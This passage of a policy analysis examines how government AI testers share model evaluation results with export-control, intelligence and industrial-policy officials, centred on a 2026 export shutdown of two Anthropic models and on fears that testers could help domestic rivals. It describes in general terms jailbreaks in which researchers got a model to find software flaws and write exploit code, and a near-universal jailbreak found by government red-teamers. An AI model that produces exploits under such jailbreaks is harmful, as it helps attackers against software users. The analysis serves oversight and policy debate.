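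None of these disputes involved a government evaluator, but a developer's employees could face the same problem when they work with one. For example, a CAISI tester might ask an engineer why a safeguard failed, when a full answer would reveal how the company trained it. An engineer unsure what the company allows may answer vaguely, and the tester may miss the flaw. The developer could reduce that risk by agreeing with CAISI in advance which subjects its staff may discuss and whom they should ask about the rest.

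## How test results reach export-control and intelligence decisions

What testers learn about a model can reach the officials who control exports without leaving the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of that department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees both, imposed controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The public evidence suggests that a report from Amazon prompted the controls, and that CAISI's tests had more influence on the department's decision to lift them than on its decision to impose them.

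### The official channels

| Who may receive results | Connection to the testers | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Same department as CAISI | Its head says CAISI does the department's assessments of models, but not which results BIS gets |
| TRAINS Taskforce | CAISI's forum for other agencies | Members' agencies may join tests and give feedback; nobody has published what they keep |
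| NSA | Its director decides which models the classified tests cover | It can get access up to 30 days before trusted partners do; the rules on sharing results are secret |
| White House | Has asked CAISI officials to report to it | CAISI's then director held technical meetings with administration officials and Anthropic after the June shutdown |
| British security agencies | UK AISI works with them and has recruited from them | They cooperate on security; the terms for sharing a developer's results are not public |

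The Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, and CAISI's predecessor chaired it. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA was among them, so the agency worked with the civilian testers well before Executive Order 14409 gave it the leading role in classified tests.

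A civilian tester may need a specialist's help to judge a model's answer. If a model explains how to shape a part for a nuclear weapon, a specialist at an Energy Department laboratory can tell whether the explanation is right, but most CAISI staff are not legally allowed to know. The specialist could check it from one transcript without knowing which company made the model. It is not public whether TRAINS members get such extracts or full results.

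Transformer reports that UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and that AISI's findings feed into regulation. No British export-control decision is publicly known to have relied on those findings.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

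On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

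Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Access to Fable 5 ended at about 10 p.m.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, puts the number of organisations at roughly 100, all American. Fable 5 remained restricted.

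The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

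### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Companies can normally read published export-control rules to find out whether they need a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement privately, by sending one company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

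The letters also involve fewer agencies than licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from those departments and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). A worrying test result could therefore lead to a worldwide restriction without anyone outside the Commerce Department having to agree.

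The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer who isn't a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule clearly fits an employee who can open a model's weights. It fits much less well for a customer who types questions and gets answers, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

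Much of the legal argument is about whether giving a customer remote access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that those opinions are still on its website. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

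The government could reply in two ways. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, equipment for cyberattacks. The government could also argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible, but the Harvard essay finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rules exclude finished software, even though a skilled programmer can similarly work backwards from it to something like its source code.

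The letter's breadth is harder to defend, because it restricted every foreigner in the world while relying partly on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign spies some factual basis, but they call a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The letter's other basis was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had never used before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

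Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether using a model over the internet is an export.

### What prompted the letter

Amazon's report is the best-supported explanation for the directive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to Bessent. Amazon would say only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Anthropic also says the directive came after the government learned of the report.

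Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Both accounts could be true, since the call could have prompted the evaluation. But Amazon called on Thursday evening and the letter went out before 5:30 on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding took less than a day.

The two sides also disagree about how serious the finding was. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said it never received details of a jailbreak with a harmful result. It later repeated the exercise and found that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5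 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic is not neutral, but some outside experts agreed with it. It showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter against the restrictions, though most of them presumably had not read the report.

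Officials gave other reasons too. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could obtain the models. An administration official told Axios that rival models were exempt because none had reached the level of Mythos. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Other officials said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. If they are right, the company's attitude mattered at least as much as the jailbreak, but a source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything.

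A finding by government testers may have contributed to the order. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's attempts to break safeguards, posted on launch day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Within hours of getting access, the team had extracted harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days of work it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the finding had influenced the order. Anthropic has maintained that nobody found a complete universal jailbreak.

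### What CAISI's tests contributed

CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, and that the decision came out of a contest between Bessent, Sacks, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Kessler's testimony is weak evidence that the evaluations did matter. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, but he did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak or recommended a restriction.

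CAISI's part in lifting the controls is clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards with and without it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the original safeguards, whose supposed weakness had justified the shutdown. The quoted words are Anthropic's, and CAISI has not published a report of its own. The Miami Herald wrote that CAISI had "approved" the new safeguards, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

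A good test result was also only one of the reasons the models returned. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. The 30 June letter cited Anthropic's commitments and a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Outsiders don't know how much each factor mattered.

They also don't know whether CAISI saw Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the first letter, whether anyone independent checked it, or what was in either BIS evaluation. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about much of this on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the agencies, contractors and outside evaluators that took part, and asked whether the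 department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. Kessler's testimony a month later left most of these questions unanswered.

### Objections to the process

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Senator Mark Warner noted in CyberScoop that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken export controls and questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, it was unclear why the department had singled out one company.

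These suspicions are reasonable but unproven. The quick settlement is slight evidence against them, because a government that wanted to retaliate would have had little reason to restore both models within three weeks.

Rasser's objection applies whatever anyone's motives were. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and also competes with it. Amazon's private report reached a cabinet secretary and helped to shut down a rival's product, with no published finding that anyone could check. Other companies now know that a private report can have this effect. Rasser wants a statutory agency that would check such a claim within 72 hours and choose a proportionate remedy, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to a temporary ban for an acute threat. CAISI would provide the agency's technical core.

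Maldonado proposes that the government follow the usual practice for software flaws, which is to tell the company in confidence, set a deadline for a fix, and escalate only if the fix fails. This would have been slower than Lutnick's letter, and the delay might have mattered if Sacks was right about the danger. Officials have published nothing that would let anyone judge whether he was.

### How officials have used tests of Chinese models

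Test results have had even less visible effect on Chinese developers. CAISI's reports describe models that are easy to jailbreak and that repeat Communist Party positions. These findings are evidence about the risks of using a model, but most of the penalties officials have discussed would punish a company for its conduct.

| Measure | What it restricts | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement or device ban | What government staff may use | Concerns about data and security; test results could add to these |
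| Entity List | What the company can buy from American suppliers | Alleged military ties and evasion of chip controls |
| Sanctions over distillation | Dealings with the company | Developers' logs of suspicious queries |
| Rule on technology services | Whether American firms may host the model | Ties to China; under one proposal, test results as well |

The first bans on DeepSeek came before any test results were public. Texas and Australia barred it from government devices within about two weeks of R1's release in January 2025, and New York soon followed. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation that September. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by an official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, says the government had tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.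 Federal officials may have used those results privately, but the states and foreign governments that acted first had no published American evaluation to rely on.

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) counts procurement bans among Washington's main tools against Chinese models. But no agency is yet publicly known to have banned a model because of a particular CAISI score.

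Delays in adding companies to the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist, show that a lack of evidence isn't always what holds officials back. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but a year later the Commerce Department had not published the decision (Reuters, 2026). A State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and of using shell companies to get American chips. At least 75 Chinese entities in chips and AI were waiting in the same way (Freifeld, 2026). The committee includes officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury, so CAISI's findings could reach it through Commerce. But another evaluation would add little once the committee has made its decision.

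Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew both a sanctions threat and a government assessment in one week of July 2026. On July 21, Bessent said of Chinese companies accused of distillation that "we have the ability to sanction them", according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Two days later, the American and British institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking skills. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the assessment came as the White House was hardening its position on China. Lutnick cited it as proof that American models still led.

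That assessment doesn't support sanctions for distillation, because it measured how well K3 could attack computers and didn't cover where K3's abilities came from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. Evidence for that claim would come mainly from Anthropic's records of who queried the model. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the translators' summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

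In mid-October, Zhou wrote that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. A month later, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that a new Commerce Department rule and American developers' countermeasures were closing off methods that Chinese companies had long relied on.

The former State Department official wants test results to play a bigger part. CAISI and other experts would first set standards for jailbreak resistance, hidden backdoors and political bias. Companies would adopt them voluntarily, and federal buyers could later write them into contracts, as the Pentagon did with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information. The Commerce Department could then bar American firms from hosting models that did not meet the standards. It already has the power to restrict foreign technology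 services, which it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

A published standard would be easier to defend in court than a private letter, and it could also apply to American models. But it would make every test more consequential for the company whose model is tested.

### White House direction of CAISI staff

The White House has become more closely involved with the testers since June, through its plan to put three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and through the informal reporting described in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months before the plan became public in October. That month President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible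 for coordinating AI policy.

The case for having CAISI staff report directly to the White House is that their expertise had too little influence. If Transformer's account of June is right, the government largely ignored specialists who had just tested Fable 5. With a direct reporting line, the White House might listen to them before the next such decision. Some supporters also think the change could bring CAISI more money.

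Opponents fear that politicians will shape the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. A CAISI tester who reports to a political adviser may find it harder to call a favoured company's model dangerous or a disfavoured company's model safe. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because CAISI's reports are unpublished.

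The informal arrangement is a particular problem for confidentiality. A developer that signed an agreement with the Commerce Department could ask which department officials would see the results. When a developer is informally asked to brief the White House, there may be no record of who learned what, and the White House coordinates trade, intelligence and industrial policy.

### Whether developers will share less

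Maldonado warns that companies may cooperate less and be less open about weaknesses if openness leads to recalls. The argument is plausible, but the June case doesn't illustrate it well. Amazon reported the jailbreak, so Anthropic could not have prevented the shutdown by telling CAISI less. According to the government, more engagement would have prevented it.

The risk a developer takes by not reporting a weakness to the government depends on how likely outsiders are to find it. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 3 percent if the developer reports the flaw, but 10 percent if an outsider reports it first, because officials suspect a cover-up. If outsiders are 50 percent likely to find the flaw, staying silent carries a 5 percent risk of a shutdown, so the developer is safer reporting it. If they are only 5 percent likely to find it, the risk of staying silent falls to 0.5 percent, and a developer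 that considered only shutdowns would not report it.

Fear of restrictions should therefore most reduce the sharing of information that only the developer has, such as internal test results or a capability that appeared late in training, which evaluators can't easily get any other way. Reporting of jailbreaks in a public model is less affected, since thousands of customers may find them.

So far, developers' public promises have moved towards sharing more with the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to expand selected agencies' early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to work with the evaluators, and report significant jailbreaks promptly. It also offered to share its reports on malicious users before publishing them and to provide computing power for government research. OpenAI showed the government its next models before launch and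 released them first to partners whose names it had shared with officials, though it called this a short-term step.

These promises are weak evidence that the companies will be candid, because both made them under pressure. Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its best models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. Such a threat can get a developer to hand over a model on time, but it can't make an engineer volunteer bad internal test results. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that they had created "a de-facto licensing regime", and applicants for a licence tend to answer only the questions they are asked.

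There is no documented case of a developer withholding a finding from CAISI because of the events of June, but this proves little, since a company that did so would have no reason to announce it. UK AISI reportedly did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, which came three months after Davies's public post about Fable 5. Anthropic may have become warier of testers who publicise weaknesses, but a tight schedule would explain the lack of access equally well.

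Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to a body that couldn't punish them, and in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports and remove the names. The regulator generally can't use the reports to penalise the people who made them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. In the United States, by contrast, CAISI, which tests AI models, and BIS, which administers export controls, are under the same secretary.

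Congress could instead require reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. But a duty to report applies only to what a company has found, so a company that expects a recall may look less hard for problems.

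Clearer rules on when the government will act might do more to keep developers open about flaws. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A developer could report a flaw like that without much worry if the government had committed in advance to restrict models only for the highest scores. The government has not done so, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in making high scores hard to reach.

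## Fears that government testers will help domestic AI companies

Some governments that test foreign companies' AI models also invest in those companies' domestic competitors. A foreign developer may therefore worry that what testers learn about its model will help those competitors. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have passed a developer's secrets to such a company. A government could more easily use test results to direct money and contracts to home companies or to write rules that favour them, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

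### The argument

The fear depends on four premises:

1. The state wants a domestic champion to succeed.
2. Its testers learn something the champion doesn't know.
3. A channel connects the testers to the champion.
4. The champion can use the knowledge before it goes out of date.

A useful leak requires all four to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If, for example, they are 90, 60, 30 and 40 percent likely, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of a useful leak is about 6 percent.

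Many governments want domestic AI companies to succeed, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models gave them another reason. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited the shutdown when she told the Financial Times that Europe must build alternatives to American models faster. She named the French developer Mistral as one of the companies the EU was counting on. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that British MPs warned that their government "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, and that the government then published a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty.

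Government testers have learned a lot about models' abilities and safeguards but apparently very little about how developers train them. This knowledge would be of little use to a domestic company trying to copy a frontier model, but it could greatly help one deciding which product to build or when to launch it.

Information could pass from government testers to domestic AI companies without a formal arrangement. For example, one minister may be responsible for both testing and investment, or a tester may move to an investment team.

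How long the knowledge stays useful depends partly on how far the domestic company trails the leaders. A company that is a year behind can still learn from methods the leaders have stopped using. But researchers may have published equivalent methods by then, and the company needs enough computing power to apply what it learns.

### Help that involves no secrets

An official could send a start-up a foreign developer's safeguard documents, but that would be a serious breach of confidence and would leave evidence. The government could also help the start-up without passing on anything the developer wrote.

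Suppose testers find that every leading American model loses track of its task after about 200 steps. They tell ministers, as their job requires, and a ministry sets up a £50 million fund for AI agents that can work for longer. The start-ups that apply are then working on their American rivals' weakest point, though they never learn why the ministry chose that subject.

Officials could also set a contract's requirements to match the skills in which a domestic company's model does best. Britain already reserves some public money for its own companies, as described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). There is no sign that test results influenced that competition.

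Setting standards is a more precise way to help a domestic company. Suppose its model gives in to 4 percent of attempted jailbreaks and a foreign rival's gives in to 7 percent. A limit of 5 percent would shut out only the rival, while a limit of 8 percent would admit both. Without test records, officials could only guess which limit would exclude the rival.

This kind of help is hard to condemn, because each decision may also be good policy. Research on a weakness that all models share is worth funding, and a strict pass mark could protect the public. Even the officials involved may not know how much the test results influenced them.

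### Where testing and promotion meet

| | Who tests | How the state helps home companies | Closest known link | Whose unreleased models the tester mainly sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI | A £500 million venture fund, computing power, contracts | One department housed both until July 2026, and one apparently does again | American companies' |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | Grants and access to supercomputers | The same institution and the same commissioner | Little public record so far |
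| China | The Cyberspace Administration | State investment funds | The regulator helped to set up an investment fund | Chinese companies' |
| United States | CAISI, and the NSA for classified tests | Export promotion and work on standards | CAISI has both jobs | American companies' |

Officials and testers in all four places have some duty to keep business secrets, but none of the four governments is publicly known to have a specific barrier between its AI testers and the officials who promote its AI industry.

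### Britain

Britain comes closest to the arrangement developers fear, because it tests mainly American models and invests in British companies. The government set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). The same department housed UK AISI.

When the unit's fund opened in April 2026, TechRound's *UK government launch sovereign AI unit* reported that staff from UK AISI and the department were involved. It named four people but did not give their roles. They may have advised on computing or recruitment without seeing any developer's documents, but if the report is right, the unit and UK AISI shared staff as well as a building. The fund's chair, James Wise, also remained a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. Test results that reached him could in principle inform private investments,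 though nothing suggests that this has happened.

In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, UK AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Sovereign AI Unit, but in November the Cabinet Office led the announcement of the fund's investment in Fractile, a British chip designer, which suggests the fund has moved there too (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The announcement quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who also speaks for the government on model testing.

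The two jobs have also overlapped at a senior level. Until the end of September, Jade Leung worked at UK AISI while also serving as the prime minister's AI adviser. Her work as adviser covered economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now UK AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is responsible for overall AI strategy, including growth. Nobody has accused her of misusing a developer's information. But an adviser who knows how the leading models compare can't entirely ignore that knowledge when a minister asks which British companies have a chance of succeeding.

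Companies backed by the UK Sovereign AI Fund would struggle to use a stolen recipe for a frontier model. The fund offers each company up to £10 million in investment and up to 1 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), according to its *Backing British AI Startups* page. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU hours to train V3, and Meta used about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

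Other kinds of knowledge would be easier to use. The fund wants to back companies that test AI systems and make them trustworthy, and a start-up selling safeguards would want to know which safeguards fail in the leading models. A chip designer could use advance knowledge of how large those models are becoming. UK AISI could avoid favouring anyone by publishing general lessons for all companies at once, as it already does with some of its research.

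The fund also gives its companies access to government procurement and support in "navigating and shaping emerging AI regulation", according to Think Digital Partners' *UK launches 500m sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026). On its page, the fund argues that Britain needn't build every model because it can "define the conditions under which models are trusted". This is a reasonable ambition for a country with a respected testing institute, but an American developer could also read it as a plan for Britain to set the rules for the developer's products while investing in other companies.

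It isn't always clear which companies count as domestic. Fractile's investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, so a leak to Fractile from a test of Google's model could benefit Google's own shareholders.

### The European Union

The European Commission enforces the AI Act and also helps European developers, for example by opening publicly funded supercomputers to start-ups. The AI Office, which it created in 2024, includes teams for regulation and safety as well as teams for innovation and research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, is also responsible for "tech sovereignty".

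European governments have already tried to shape AI rules with domestic companies in mind. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France was home to the developer Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The final law included binding rules, but it placed the heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that few if any European models had reached. Officials didn't need secret test results for any of this, but such results could help them set a future threshold more precisely.

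Mistral must follow the AI Act too. The Office's power to evaluate models is only months old, so it is too early to judge whether the Office treats foreign developers differently.

### China

China's regulator can demand more information about training than Western testers are known to have received. Under rules in force since 2023, AI services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch. Officials can ask a developer to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing models with batches of questions and reviewing training data.

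The Cyberspace Administration also has investment ties to ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, and it assesses the models of ByteDance's competitors. It helped set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017, and in 2021 a company partly owned by that fund took a 1 percent stake and a board seat in an important ByteDance subsidiary. In January 2025 the state launched an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

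OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models to the public in mainland China, so China's regulator has no reason to ask for them before release. A small Chinese developer with a well-connected competitor has more to fear from these assessments than the American companies do.

Foreign companies in other industries have complained about Chinese regulators for years. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported complaints that licensing reviews forced companies to disclose technical secrets to expert panels, some of whose members might have ties to competitors. In a 2020 trade agreement, China promised to keep experts who compete with a company from seeing the information it submits to regulators. The promise shows that both governments took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often secrets had leaked.

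### The United States

CAISI's job is to promote American AI as well as test it. NIST calls the centre a key element in its efforts to secure and advance American leadership in AI. When Lutnick announced CAISI in June 2025, he told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. NIST (2025) added that CAISI would collaborate with other Commerce Department bureaus, one of which promotes exports of American AI.

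The clearest documented case of a government using test results to help home companies is Lutnick's response to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. He said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a message American companies would want foreign buyers to hear. The evaluation involved no secrets, because anyone could download the models, and CAISI's security findings gave buyers a real reason for caution.

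Foreign developers have little to fear from CAISI's early access, since the known agreements cover only American companies. An American developer might instead worry that officials favor one of its American competitors. The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows that it doesn't treat all developers alike, but there is no evidence that it has shared Anthropic's test results with a competitor.

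### What East German espionage was worth

Companies might not be able to use industrial secrets that their government passes on, but the best evidence, from East Germany, suggests that some can. The East German secret police, the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared East and West Germany's total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They estimated that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

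The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) implies that East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989. If so, the published estimate means it would have been only about 30 percent as productive without the stolen information. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half as large, so the estimated effect depends a lot on how it is calculated.

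The data came from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall largely by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, with the date each piece arrived and keywords describing it. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the matched pieces concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

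They then examined whether an industry caught up with its West German counterpart after receiving more information. In simplified form, their main result was:

*change in gap* = −0.049 × *information received* + *other factors*

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and its change is measured over the next three years. Information received is the number of pieces of information from the previous three years per million euros of the industry's output. The other factors include patent applications and the initial gap.

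Suppose a West German industry is three times as productive as the same industry in East Germany. If the East German industry receives 1.4 more pieces of information per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, the log productivity gap shrinks by about 0.069. The West German industry is then 2.8 times as productive.

The Stasi might have spied most on industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson also estimated the effect of spying in two other ways. First, they used only the variation in spying that came from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had placed before later priorities emerged. Second, they studied what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger estimates than their main method. The same information had no clear relationship with productivity in 18 other Western economies, which didn't receive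 it.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few items. Stasi evaluators graded only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and those had by far the largest effect. But items with low grades also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades did not perfectly track how much an item helped.

Information helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large where the gap was smallest as where it was largest. East German engineers presumably needed to be fairly advanced to make sense of what the spies brought back.

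East Germany still fell further behind in electronics, the Stasi's main target. West German productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached 6.6 times without the espionage. Industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents, which suggests that spying partly replaced their own research.

### How much of this applies to AI

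The Stasi had a much better channel to industry than any AI evaluator is known to have. East German companies could order the secrets they wanted from it, and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi office on site. In November 1986 the company's director requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and received material in 1988. A wait that long would make many AI secrets useless, although software engineers can apply a new method much faster than a factory can.

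East German companies also had few alternatives, because Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to them. A British start-up can usually buy access to an American model and study published research. The case for stealing secrets would be stronger if export controls like those of June 2026 became permanent.

Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge some of these limits, according to BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*. They think their findings apply best to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

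One finding that probably does apply here is that advanced industries benefit most. If so, the other leading American developers could make the best use of a leak from CAISI, followed by the strongest Chinese ones. A typical company in the British fund's portfolio would gain less from the same documents. The finding that a few items provided most of the benefit is less reassuring, because an evaluator's archive could be small and still contain one very valuable training method.

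The East German study offers little evidence about harm to the victims, since companies in the two Germanies hardly competed. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied publicly known espionage against American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of cases. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years. Companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft caused the losses.

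American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net gain. A developer can therefore lose a lot from a leak even if domestic companies gain nothing. The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research, so a single theft would probably hurt them less. Most of these cases involved hackers or disloyal employees, and publicly known cases may be unusually serious.

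One of the cases resembles a leak of test results. An employee of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave Orbit's pricing information to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit without needing to know how to make a better sprinkler.

### Whether anyone has raised this fear about AI testing

No frontier developer is publicly known to have accused a government evaluator of helping a domestic competitor. When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, it complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. But a company that depends on a government's goodwill might keep any suspicion of favoritism to itself.

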